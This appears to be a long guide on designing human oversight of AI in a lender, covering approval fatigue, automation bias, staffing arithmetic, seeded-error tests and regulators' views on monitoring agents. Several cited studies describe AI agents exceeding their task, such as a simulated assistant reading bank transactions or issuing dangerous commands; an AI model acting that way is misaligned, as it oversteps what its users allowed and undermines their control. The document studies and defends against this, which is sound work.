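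Approval is the only one of the other three controls that reliably brings in a person's judgement before harm occurs. It suits serious, hard-to-reverse actions that are few enough for someone to consider properly. AESIA usually recommends it for high-risk uses, even at high volume, and advises against supervision there because the damage to people's rights may be hard to reverse. That is sound advice for loan refusals. But approval delays every case, and too many requests can make it ineffective. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, users had switched on automatic approval when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These were reports of harm, so they cannot show how often automatic approval turns out well, and programmers working alone differ from loan officers with a legal duty. Even so, a firm that asks for approval of trivial actions is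 teaching its staff to approve requests without considering them.

Supervision works when people can reverse the action and when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. It also needs a limit on the total effect, because many small actions can add up to serious damage. Suppose the lender's assistant can refund up to $20 and handles about 670 conversations a day. A fault that made it refund everyone the full $20 would cost about $13,400 a day. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop the refunds early and give the manager time to investigate.

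In sampled review, staff later read a selection of what the system did, and nobody watches it live. This takes little staff time and can reveal patterns, but it comes too late for the customers in the sample unless the lender corrects their cases. It suits frequent actions that do little harm.

A lender can sometimes make an action safer instead of adding reviewers. Zhong and colleagues suggest holding an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can review them all at the end and discard the bad ones. Only irreversible effects then need approval in advance. The lender could do the same with address changes and routine letters. The assistant would prepare them during the day, and a member of staff would check the list at four o'clock, before any change takes effect or any letter is sent.

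### What the reviewer sees

A loan officer needs the case file, the model's output, the main reasons for it and the model's known limits. The file should contain the original documents, because a summary written by the same system can repeat its mistakes, for example by leaving out an applicant's second job that would have made the loan affordable.

AESIA's guide uses an imaginary system that proposes welfare payments to families, and its list of what officials should see adapts well to lending. Officials should see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. The system should also be able to show a family what would have to change for a refused application to succeed. A loan officer can check that kind of explanation against the documents, which they can't do with a bare score of 412. If the screen shows that the application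 would have passed with $300 more monthly income, the officer knows to look for missing income.

Known limits are harder to supply, because the provider may not disclose them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. It finds that gaps in technical information pass down the supply chain, so the deployer may struggle to oversee the system. The example lender can partly fill such gaps with its own test results, and it should also display what it does not know. For example, if nobody has tested the model on applicants with foreign credit histories, a note should tell the officer so, because the officer could take the lack of a note to mean that the model is approved for those applicants.

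Reviewers need more than information about the case. In the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants wanted to have a clear role, understand the AI's abilities, contribute meaningfully to the result and have contact with other reviewers. Some found it more satisfying to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there. Loan officers could compare difficult refusals in a short weekly meeting, where they might find that they are all overruling the model for the same reason.

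### Judging before or after the AI

An officer who sees the model's recommendation to decline first may look through the file for reasons to decline. The lender can avoid this by showing the officer the documents first and asking for a provisional view of approve, decline or unsure. The software then shows the model's recommendation, and the officer makes the final decision. This also gives the lender a record of what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation.

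Forming a view from scratch takes longer, and the officer cannot use the model's reasons to decide where to look. An officer in a hurry may also enter "unsure" every time without forming a view.

If the queue contains only the 3,000 applications that the model recommends declining, reviewers will know the recommendation even if the word "decline" is hidden. To prevent this, the lender would have to mix in some of the other 7,000. Adding 300 recommended approvals at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours a month, or one more person. That is substantial extra work, but it would also get some of the approvals reviewed, including their interest rates.

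For most firms, a reasonable compromise is to ask reviewers for a provisional view before they see the model's output, but only in a random share of cases and in categories where the model has been weak. In the rest, reviewers can see everything at once. For investment drafts, the extra step is quick enough to use every time, because an adviser can note a client's aims and tolerance for loss before opening the draft.

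### Authority, training and the power to stop

An officer has authority if their decision takes effect without resistance. Many firms require a manager to countersign when an officer overrules the model but not when they agree with it. These firms may have good reasons, since human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, as Gaube and colleagues point out. It is better for a second person to check a sample of both kinds of decision, so that agreeing with the model is no easier than overruling it.

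Training should cover the business decision as well as the software. To judge the model's assessment of affordability, an officer must be able to assess affordability without it. AESIA recommends testing staff on what they have learned and paying special attention when a new version of the data or the model arrives. Officers may have spent a year learning the old version's weaknesses, so the second recommendation is easy to forget. VDE expects EN 18229-1, a European standard in preparation, to cover the competence requirements that providers put in their instructions for deployers.

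The system also needs an off switch, whichever form of oversight the lender chooses. AESIA calls for a way to deactivate it immediately and a continuity plan to keep the underlying process going. Any loan officer should be able to put a case on hold. A named person on each shift should be able to pause the whole model without first proving that something is wrong.

An off switch is of little use unless there is a workable plan for operating without the system. Assessing all 10,000 applications by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take the lender more than 3,300 hours a month. Its realistic fallback is to handle urgent cases first and tell applicants that decisions will take longer. The person with the switch needs to know beforehand that management accepts this.

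### Loan decisions and the staffing sum

Loan refusals suit case-by-case approval because each concerns one person, an officer can examine the evidence, and the applicant can usually wait a day. Huang and Zhou outline a system for small-business loans in which the AI only recommends and a credit officer decides. Their design allows four hours for each application, far more than a consumer lender has.

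| Review of 3,000 recommended refusals | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes each | 300 | 3 |
| 20 minutes each | 1,000 | 10 |
| 6 minutes each, plus 14 more for a third of them | 533 | 6 |

This calculation assumes that each person reviews for 100 hours a month and spends the rest of their time on training, leave, meetings and applicants' questions. It leaves no slack, so if one of three reviewers is off sick for a month, the other two have four minutes per case.

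In six minutes, an officer can read the application, the score and the main reasons for it, and glance at a payslip. In 20 minutes, the officer can also compare the payslip with the bank statements, notice that the model has counted a one-off repair bill as regular spending, and perhaps ring the applicant. The lender has to measure whether the extra time catches more errors. If it specifies a 20-minute review but hires only three officers, they will have just six minutes for each application.

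If the lender cannot pay for ten reviewers, it could start by working out what the seven extra people would achieve. At $6,000 a month each, they cost $42,000 a month. If, as before, 60 of the 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong, and the quick review corrects 15 of them and the careful one 45, each additional corrected refusal costs $1,400. The lender may earn less than that on the loan, in which case its own accounts would not justify the expense. Those accounts leave out the applicant's loss, which is a reason not to leave this decision to the head of lending alone.

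The two-stage review in the table's last row is probably the best of the cheaper options. Officers spend six minutes on every file and send about a third for a fuller examination. They should choose these files by their contents, such as conflicting documents or irregular income, rather than by the model's confidence, and add some at random. The remaining 2,000 applicants get only the six-minute review, so the lender has to check that this is enough time for simple cases.

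Making applicants wait does not solve the problem on its own, because three people spending 20 minutes on each case finish only 900 cases a month, and the backlog grows by 2,100.

If no affordable review works, the lender can use the model for fewer applications or stop using it for refusals. Where the law permits, it can also automate some decisions, tell applicants so, and assign its reviewers to the cases that people contest. The AI Act's oversight duties and Colorado's notice requirements would still apply. Many applicants would be better off with an acknowledged automated decision and a proper appeal than with a signature from someone who had no time to read the file. The lender should not keep a policy of 20-minute reviews while employing only enough reviewers to spend six minutes on each case.

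### Customer conversations

It is impractical for staff to approve each of the assistant's messages. If its 20,000 monthly conversations contain six replies each, and a person takes 30 seconds to check a reply, the lender needs 1,000 hours a month, as many as for the careful loan review. Customers would also have to wait for every answer. The lender has to control the assistant by limiting what it can do, handing conversations over to staff, and reviewing a sample of them.

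The limits should cover what the assistant says as well as what it does. The lender can have the account system insert payment dates and balances, so that the language model never writes them. It can restrict answers about refunds to approved text and block promises about credit or hardship arrangements. Automated checks can stop a reply that contradicts the policy page. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that in two pilot projects by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), language models showed strong potential for simplifying complex information, but validating their output required both human judgement and automated tools.

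Handover to a member of staff should happen whenever a customer asks for it, and automatically when the subject is arrears, bereavement or a complaint, or when the assistant has failed twice to answer. Linklaters, a law firm, warns that automation can remove human support where it would have helped, particularly for vulnerable customers. The employee should receive the transcript so that a distressed customer doesn't have to start again. The lender also has to staff handovers. If 5% of conversations go to a person and take 12 minutes each, they will take 200 hours a month and require two people.

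Random sampling picks up common errors better than rare ones. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a false statement about money and that staff read 200 at random. They will find two on average, but there is a 13% chance that they find none (0.99^200 is about 0.13). At six minutes per conversation, reading this sample takes 20 hours. The lender should therefore add a larger sample of the conversations where a mistake would do the most harm, starting with those about arrears. When staff find a false statement, they should search the other conversations for it and contact everyone who received it.

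### Regulated data

Some data, such as health details, identity documents and credit files, comes with legal limits on who may use it and why. A person should approve access to such data, or its disclosure, before it happens. Zhong and colleagues observe that an agent that has read a secret cannot unread it, so a later correction cannot replace prior approval.

They attach the rule to the location of the data, so it applies whatever command the agent uses. The lender should do the same. A rule that forbids the assistant from using its "open document" function leaves a gap if the search function also returns passport text. A rule on the passport store itself covers both routes.

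An approver needs to see whose data the system is requesting, which fields, how many records, for what purpose, and who will have access to them and for how long. The approver should be able to grant only part of a request. If the drafting tool requests a client's whole file, the approver might release the list of investments and withhold a note about the client's illness. The approver should be someone responsible for the data, not the adviser waiting for the draft, who has an obvious reason to say yes.

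Access and disclosure need separate approvals. An adviser may have good reason to let the tool read a note about a client's illness, since the illness could affect how much risk the client can bear. But sending the note to the company that runs the tool discloses it to another party.

If people had to approve every request, they would start clicking "approve" without reading. One standing approval can instead cover all requests from logged-in customers for their own balance, provided that it limits the assistant to the account of the customer asking and expires after a set period. Any request outside those limits, such as one for two customers' records at once, should go to a person for approval.

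### Financial recommendations

A qualified adviser should sign each investment recommendation before the client sees it. Financial regulators hold the firm responsible whatever technology it uses, and a signature from someone who understands the client is a straightforward way to exercise that responsibility.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept its focus on advisers' fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first, and gave growing attention to AI, in its examination priorities for the year to 30 September 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The SEC does not appear to have published the next year's priorities by early December. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, went into more detail in its annual report of 9 December 2025. FINRA stresses continued human involvement while staying neutral about technology, according to Goodwin (2026). InvestmentNews'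 *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that the risks FINRA lists from AI agents include acting without human sign-off and exceeding their intended authority. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a firm's supervisory duties change materially once a system takes action rather than only generating content. On that reading, the lender's supervisory duties would change if its tool began to send its drafts to clients or place orders.

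The FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services in 2026. The law firm TLT describes the review's "autonomy spectrum", along which people move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries for AI agents and overseeing the results. Dynamic Planner, which sells software to advisers, expects most regulated advice to stay at the less autonomous end for some time, where an adviser directs the work and signs it off. It also reports that the review welcomes the idea that some advice could soon be fully automated, so British firms should not assume that an adviser's sign-off will always be standard. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports no change to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable, or to the Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets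 out expectations for firms and technology providers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2024), expects firms that use AI with retail clients to follow MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, and to act in the client's best interest. ESMA holds a firm's management body responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It is less clear which member of staff a firm should name when a recommendation comes from a partly automated process, and ESMA received a question about this in March 2026.

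The lender's own procedure should make it difficult to sign without thinking. It should show the adviser the draft beside the client's aims, existing investments, need for cash and capacity for loss, with a source for each factual claim and the cost of each product. The adviser should then write a sentence or two explaining why the recommendation suits this client. An explanation that would fit any client suggests that the adviser did not properly review the draft. The signature should apply to one exact version, so that any later change by the tool cancels it. The client portal should not show unsigned drafts.

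When drafting gets faster, firms are tempted to have each adviser approve more recommendations. If an adviser used to write four a day and now signs 12, the firm has cut the time for thinking about each client by two-thirds, even though a qualified person still signs every document.

### Common design faults

Many approval prompts do not state the consequences of approving. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports. A loan officer who sees "Confirm recommendation?" has to remember what confirming does. A better prompt would read, "Refuse this $8,000 loan. The letter goes out at 5 pm today." The button for the alternative should be equally prominent and labeled with its own result. If refusing takes one click and approving opens a two-page form, the lender has made it harder to disagree with a recommended refusal than to accept it.

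Throughput targets do this too. Suppose it takes five minutes to agree with the model and 15 to overrule it, because the officer has to call the applicant and write an explanation. With a target of ten cases an hour, an officer who overrules one case finishes exactly on time, but one who finds two errors needs 70 minutes. Managers may never tell officers to agree with the model, but officers will learn to do so from their performance reviews. The lender can count an override as three cases, or drop individual targets and plan for the team's total hours. It should not reward overrides as such, because officers would then have a reason to reject good recommendations.

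A third fault is to review approvals but not refusals. Lenders tend to do this because a bad loan costs them money and is easy to identify once the borrower stops paying. A wrong refusal leaves no such evidence, because an applicant who never got the loan cannot prove that they would have repaid it. Huang and Zhou treat the two kinds of error in lending as about equally harmful. That may be true in total, but a wrong refusal mainly harms the applicant, and the lender chooses which decisions to review. The British recruiters who studied the green candidates and skimmed the red ones made a similar mistake.

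The same fault could appear in the lender's assistant. A manager who follows the running total of refunds will notice if the assistant pays too much. But if it turns down customers who are entitled to a refund, the total falls and the month looks good. The manager's sample should therefore include refused refunds, and the dashboard should show how many refunds the assistant refuses as well as how much it pays.

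## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A lender can hire ten reviewers, give them 20 minutes for each file and show them the right documents, and still not know whether they notice the model's mistakes. To find out, it needs to measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers notice and correct. Nobody can calculate this rate from ordinary work, because the total number of wrong outputs is unknown. Experimenters solve this by planting the errors themselves. In recent tests of people approving an AI assistant's actions, the catch rate has ranged from about 5% to about 60%.

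### Approving one request after another

The lowest figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The company makes Claude Code, a programming assistant that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default for many subscribers instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study behind the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. They approved requests as they came up in a test environment. Once in each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester let it through.

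The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones. The check performed equally well throughout.

Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, which is less than half their overall rate. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. A firm using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Six catches are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they give some reason to doubt that a person will notice whatever the software misses.

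Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures exclude sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

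People did much better in a smaller test with more varied errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but this was arguably not a failure, since many travellers would be glad of the call. Excluding that action, participants in this group blocked 68%.

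Another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and they mostly approved the actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the participant's approval. Yan recruited some of the group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Even so, a lender that sets standing rules for its customer assistant should recognize that an "ask" rule mostly defers the decision.

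Participants in all of Yan's groups, including those who blocked the least, said they felt a high degree of control. Asking loan officers whether they feel in control would therefore be a poor way to evaluate their work. Past approvals are also a poor guide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that stopped asking about whatever its users usually approve could therefore be misreading what they want.

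### Experts who see the machine's answer first

Fatigue is only part of the problem. Automation bias can mislead even an expert who has plenty of time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

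Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports a similar problem in a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which forty clinicians each diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Because this is a share of errors, not of scans, the AI may still have made the clinicians more accurate overall.

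Checking harder does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which participants were told that a language model was usually but not always right. In one study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another, with 192 participants, half read arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with the model. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A lender could similarly show officers the best case for granting a loan beside the model's reasons for refusing it, provided it also checks how many sound refusals the officers then overturn.

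Recchia and colleagues also summarise Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI. If that holds for lending, officers will add most where they have information the model lacks, for example because they can ring the applicant.

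### Lending and hiring

A 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, comes closer to the lender's situation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 banking and human resources professionals recruited in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers' pay depended on how much of a small loan one of their chosen applicants had repaid in an earlier game, so they had a reason to choose well.

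Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so the warning had little visible effect. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

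These professionals often rejected the AI's advice, however. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, but they departed from it partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. A manager who counted only disagreements would have thought they were exercising independent judgment, and the discrimination would have continued.

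In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where their own idea of fairness differed. No screen design removes this conflict. These participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

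The explanation on the screen can also affect whether reviewers catch errors. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions, some caused by incorrect data and others by flaws in the algorithm's logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for consumers to notice incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic. The effect on loan officers may differ, because they have training and documents that consumers lack. The lender should still test its review screen with both kinds of error before assuming that more explanation is better.

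### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments followed loan officers through months of real applications, and the differences do not all point the same way.

Claude Code's testers were trying to write software and each request interrupted them, but reviewing is part of a loan officer's job. The officer also has minutes for each case instead of seconds, and a wrong decision affects a real applicant. These differences should raise the catch rate. However, the testers only had to read a dangerous command to catch it, whereas a wrong income figure looks ordinary until someone compares it with a bank statement.

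If three officers share 3,000 recommended refusals a month, each reads 1,000, or about 50 every working day. The testers' catch rate had dropped to about 5% after that many prompts. Loan files vary more than permission requests and take longer to read, so officers may tire more slowly, but they also return to the same queue the next morning.

I would not carry any of the percentages over to a loan office.

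The experiments give reason to distrust human review that hasn't been measured, and they suggest what to measure. But a lender has to measure its own officers to learn what share of errors they catch.

An organization's past records will not show whether its reviewers catch errors. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a fintech company where an AI model processes every small-business loan application and loan officers make the final decision. Such a company's records can show how the approved loans turned out, but they reveal little about wrong refusals that officers failed to correct.

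### Why the override rate cannot prove good review

Many managers will turn to the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to count from the override log that a firm should keep anyway. Unfortunately, it combines three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate, and f is the rate at which reviewers override correct outputs. The first term counts the errors reviewers catch, and the second counts the correct outputs they override. Very different combinations of these rates can produce the same total, as shown by two versions of the lender's month, both with f at 1%.

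| 3,000 recommended refusals | Weak model, poor review | Strong model, good review |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 20% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations | 150 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 28.8 |
| Needless overrides | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Total overrides | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Override rate | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Wrong refusals sent to applicants | 120 | 1.2 |

The head of lending would see 1.95% on the dashboard whether 120 people were wrongly refused or about one was.

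Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall by half over a year, the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably true, but a plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and nobody knows how many of the plans or permissions deserved rejection.

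The override rate can, however, show that reviewers are missing errors. Catching an error requires an override, so the share of errors caught can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the lender estimates from tests that 2% of recommended refusals are wrong, and officers override only 0.5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors. They may be catching far fewer, since some overrides will reverse correct refusals.

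### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known error, placed among real ones to see whether the reviewer notices. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping". The description is awkwardly worded, but the exercise appears to involve supplying deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI.

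Suppose the lender seeds 100 wrong refusals and its officers catch 60. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.096). If 60 of the month's real recommendations are wrong, officers are probably letting through 18 to 30 of them, assuming real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones.

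The margin of error shrinks slowly as the lender adds seeded cases, from about 19 points with 25 cases to three points with about 1,000. A fall from 60 catches in one batch of 100 to 50 in the next could easily be chance. Scores for individual officers are even less reliable, because three officers who share 100 seeded cases see only about 33 each. The lender should use these scores to decide who needs help and keep them out of performance reviews.

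The main alternative is to reread past decisions carefully, which is much slower. If officers miss 45 of the month's 60 errors, a random 300 of the refusals they accepted will contain only four or five of the missed errors. Rereading those 300 at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Rereading on a small scale is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

#### Choosing the errors

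A seeded error should be one that a competent officer could find in the file, and two experienced people should agree that it is findable before the lender uses the case. Suitable errors include an overlooked second job, a one-off repair bill that the model has counted as regular spending, and a debt belonging to someone else with the same name. The lender should report the results by type of error, since officers may catch nearly every missing payslip but hardly any misattributed debts.

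The lender should also seed some cases in which the refusal is correct. An officer who overturned every refusal would have a catch rate of 100%, and only these cases would reveal the problem. The lender can also use them to estimate f.

Seeding too many cases at once would distort the result. If 60 of 3,000 real recommendations are wrong, adding 100 wrong ones in the same month raises the share of errors from 2% to just over 5%, and officers who keep finding errors may start to look harder. Adding 25 a month for four months raises the share to only 2.8%. The lender would wait longer for a usable figure, but it would be closer to how officers perform in normal work. Officers should know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones.

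The risk function should run the exercise, because the head of lending has an interest in a good score. The ICO advises firms to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance, and to report results to senior management. Fixing the target in advance matters most, because a firm that gets a disappointing result, such as 45%, may be tempted to decide that it was acceptable.

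Results from seeded cases can also settle whether to employ three reviewers or ten, because they would test the catch rates assumed in the earlier comparison, 25% for a six-minute review and 75% for a 20-minute one. If the six-minute review caught half the errors, the seven extra reviewers would correct only 15 more refusals a month, at a cost of $2,800 per additional correction instead of $1,400.

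Officers should hear about a missed case soon afterwards, with the file open in front of them. That would give them some of the feedback that the European professionals said they lacked.

#### Keeping seeded cases away from customers

The lender should build seeded cases around fictional applicants. If it altered a real customer's file instead, it could mistakenly send that person a refusal or leave a false income figure on their record.

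The officer's screen must not show that a case is seeded, but every system behind it must be able to recognise one. The software that sends letters, pays out loans or reports to credit agencies should refuse to process any case with a seeded number, and the lender should test this before the first seeded case enters the queue. Officers sometimes ring applicants, so the telephone number in the file should reach a colleague who can play the applicant. At the end of each day, someone should confirm that the number of seeded cases removed equals the number put in.

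The lender also has to keep seeded cases out of its monthly statistics and any data used to retrain the model. Otherwise the model could learn from errors that the lender invented.

Investment drafts need an extra precaution, because an adviser may discuss a draft with the client before signing it. The lender could create a file for a fictional client who needs their savings within six months, then seed a draft that recommends locking the money away for five years. For the customer assistant, it can add invented transcripts containing a false payment date to the sample that staff read. No customer sees those transcripts, so this is the easiest of the three tests to run safely.

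### The dispute over human review

Some financial regulators doubt that case-by-case review can remain a main control. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI's effects on financial stability in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 29 June (Breeden, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She gave shopping and trading agents as examples.

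Earlier that month, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation. The report identifies six models of oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For AI agents, it points to "human-in-command", in which people set the boundaries of what an agent may do but do not approve individual decisions. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so the FSB expects that other AI systems will increasingly have to monitor agents for problems and alert a person.

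*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from both bodies consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Industry has raised similar doubts. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents.

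These objections are mostly about scale, and they are persuasive for the lender's customer assistant, whose messages nobody could approve one by one. They are much weaker for loan refusals. People can review three thousand decisions a month if the lender pays for enough reviewers, and each decision is separate, with a file that an officer can read. A lender that quoted Breeden to justify dropping that review would be applying a remark about autonomous agents too broadly.

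Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, Green argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require, and that requiring it therefore does harm by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to submit that case to public review.

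Adding reviewers would not answer Green's point, which applies even when someone reads every case. Later experiments mostly support the claim that people miss errors, though Yan's participants blocked more than half of the excess actions when each action required their approval. Seeded cases would supply part of the evidence Green asked for. If they show that the review does not work, the lender should stop presenting it as a safeguard.

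Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, links oversight to preventing discrimination and to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy. The research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. A refused applicant may reasonably want to deal with someone who can listen, explain the decision and change it.

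The reply is strongest for reviews that the applicant asks for. In an appeal, the applicant tells the officer what is wrong and brings the missing payslip, so the officer doesn't have to search the file for an error that may not exist. This kind of information lets a person improve on the model. The reply is weaker for routine approval. An officer's name on a refusal gives the applicant someone to hold responsible, but if that officer had six minutes for the review and caught a quarter of the errors, the responsibility belongs with whoever set that time limit.

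Appeals need measuring too, because an officer who hears 150 a month can fall into the habit of upholding the model's refusals. The lender can check for this by giving the officer invented appeals in which the new evidence clearly shows that the refusal was wrong.

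## Testing a system before release

Reviewers miss some of a system's errors, so before customers depend on the system, the lender needs to know how many errors to expect. Ordinary software tests do not provide that number. Programmers who test a refund function enter a $15 fee, check that the account receives $15, and can expect the same result tomorrow. The lender still needs such tests, for example to confirm that its assistant cannot exceed the refund limit. But a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the next customer words it differently, and a loan model that works as intended will still refuse some people who would have repaid.

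Expanded testing adds an estimate of how often the system will harm people in realistic use and who will be harmed. It also covers the staff who work with the system, because customers experience the combined result of what the staff and the system do.

### From harms to pass marks

The team begins by listing the harms the system could cause. Someone who handles complaints should help, because they will think of cases a programmer would miss, such as a widower writing from his late wife's account.

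Each harm then needs a definition of failure that two people reading the same transcript would apply in the same way. "Misleads customers" is too vague to count consistently, so testers can instead count the conversations in which the assistant states a fee, date or entitlement that contradicts the account record or the published policy.

| Harm | What counts as a failure | Pass mark (illustrative) |
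|---|---|---|
| Loan model turns away good borrowers | It would refuse a past borrower who repaid | At most 10% overall, and no group more than 3 points above the overall rate |
| Assistant makes a false promise | It contradicts the account record or policy on money | None in 3,000 realistic conversations |
| Assistant misses a complaint | It neither records the complaint nor hands it to staff | At most 10 in 400 complaints |
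| Any system discloses another person's data | It retrieves or shows any of that data | None, whatever the tester tries |
| Drafting tool recommends an unsuitable product | Two advisers separately judge it unsuitable | At most 1 in 200 drafts |

The lender can set a pass mark by calculating how many customers a given error rate would affect each month. At 20,000 conversations a month, a 0.5% rate of false promises would mislead 100 customers. The lender can also compare the assistant with its present process. If its staff miss 6% of complaints, an assistant that misses 2.5% is an improvement, though the lender may still want a lower rate.

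The head of lending and the risk function should both sign off on the pass marks before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, if the assistant misses 12 complaints when the limit is 10, a team with a launch date could easily reclassify two of them as expressions of frustration and pass the test. If a definition does turn out to be wrong, the team can correct it and test again with new cases.

### Choosing the cases

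The lender needs a realistic set of test cases and a hard set. The lender can build the assistant's realistic set by drawing at random from a year of past customer conversations and removing the personal details. A full year matters because customers ask about different things at Christmas and when tax bills arrive. The hard set contains rare but dangerous situations in much larger numbers than would occur in real life.

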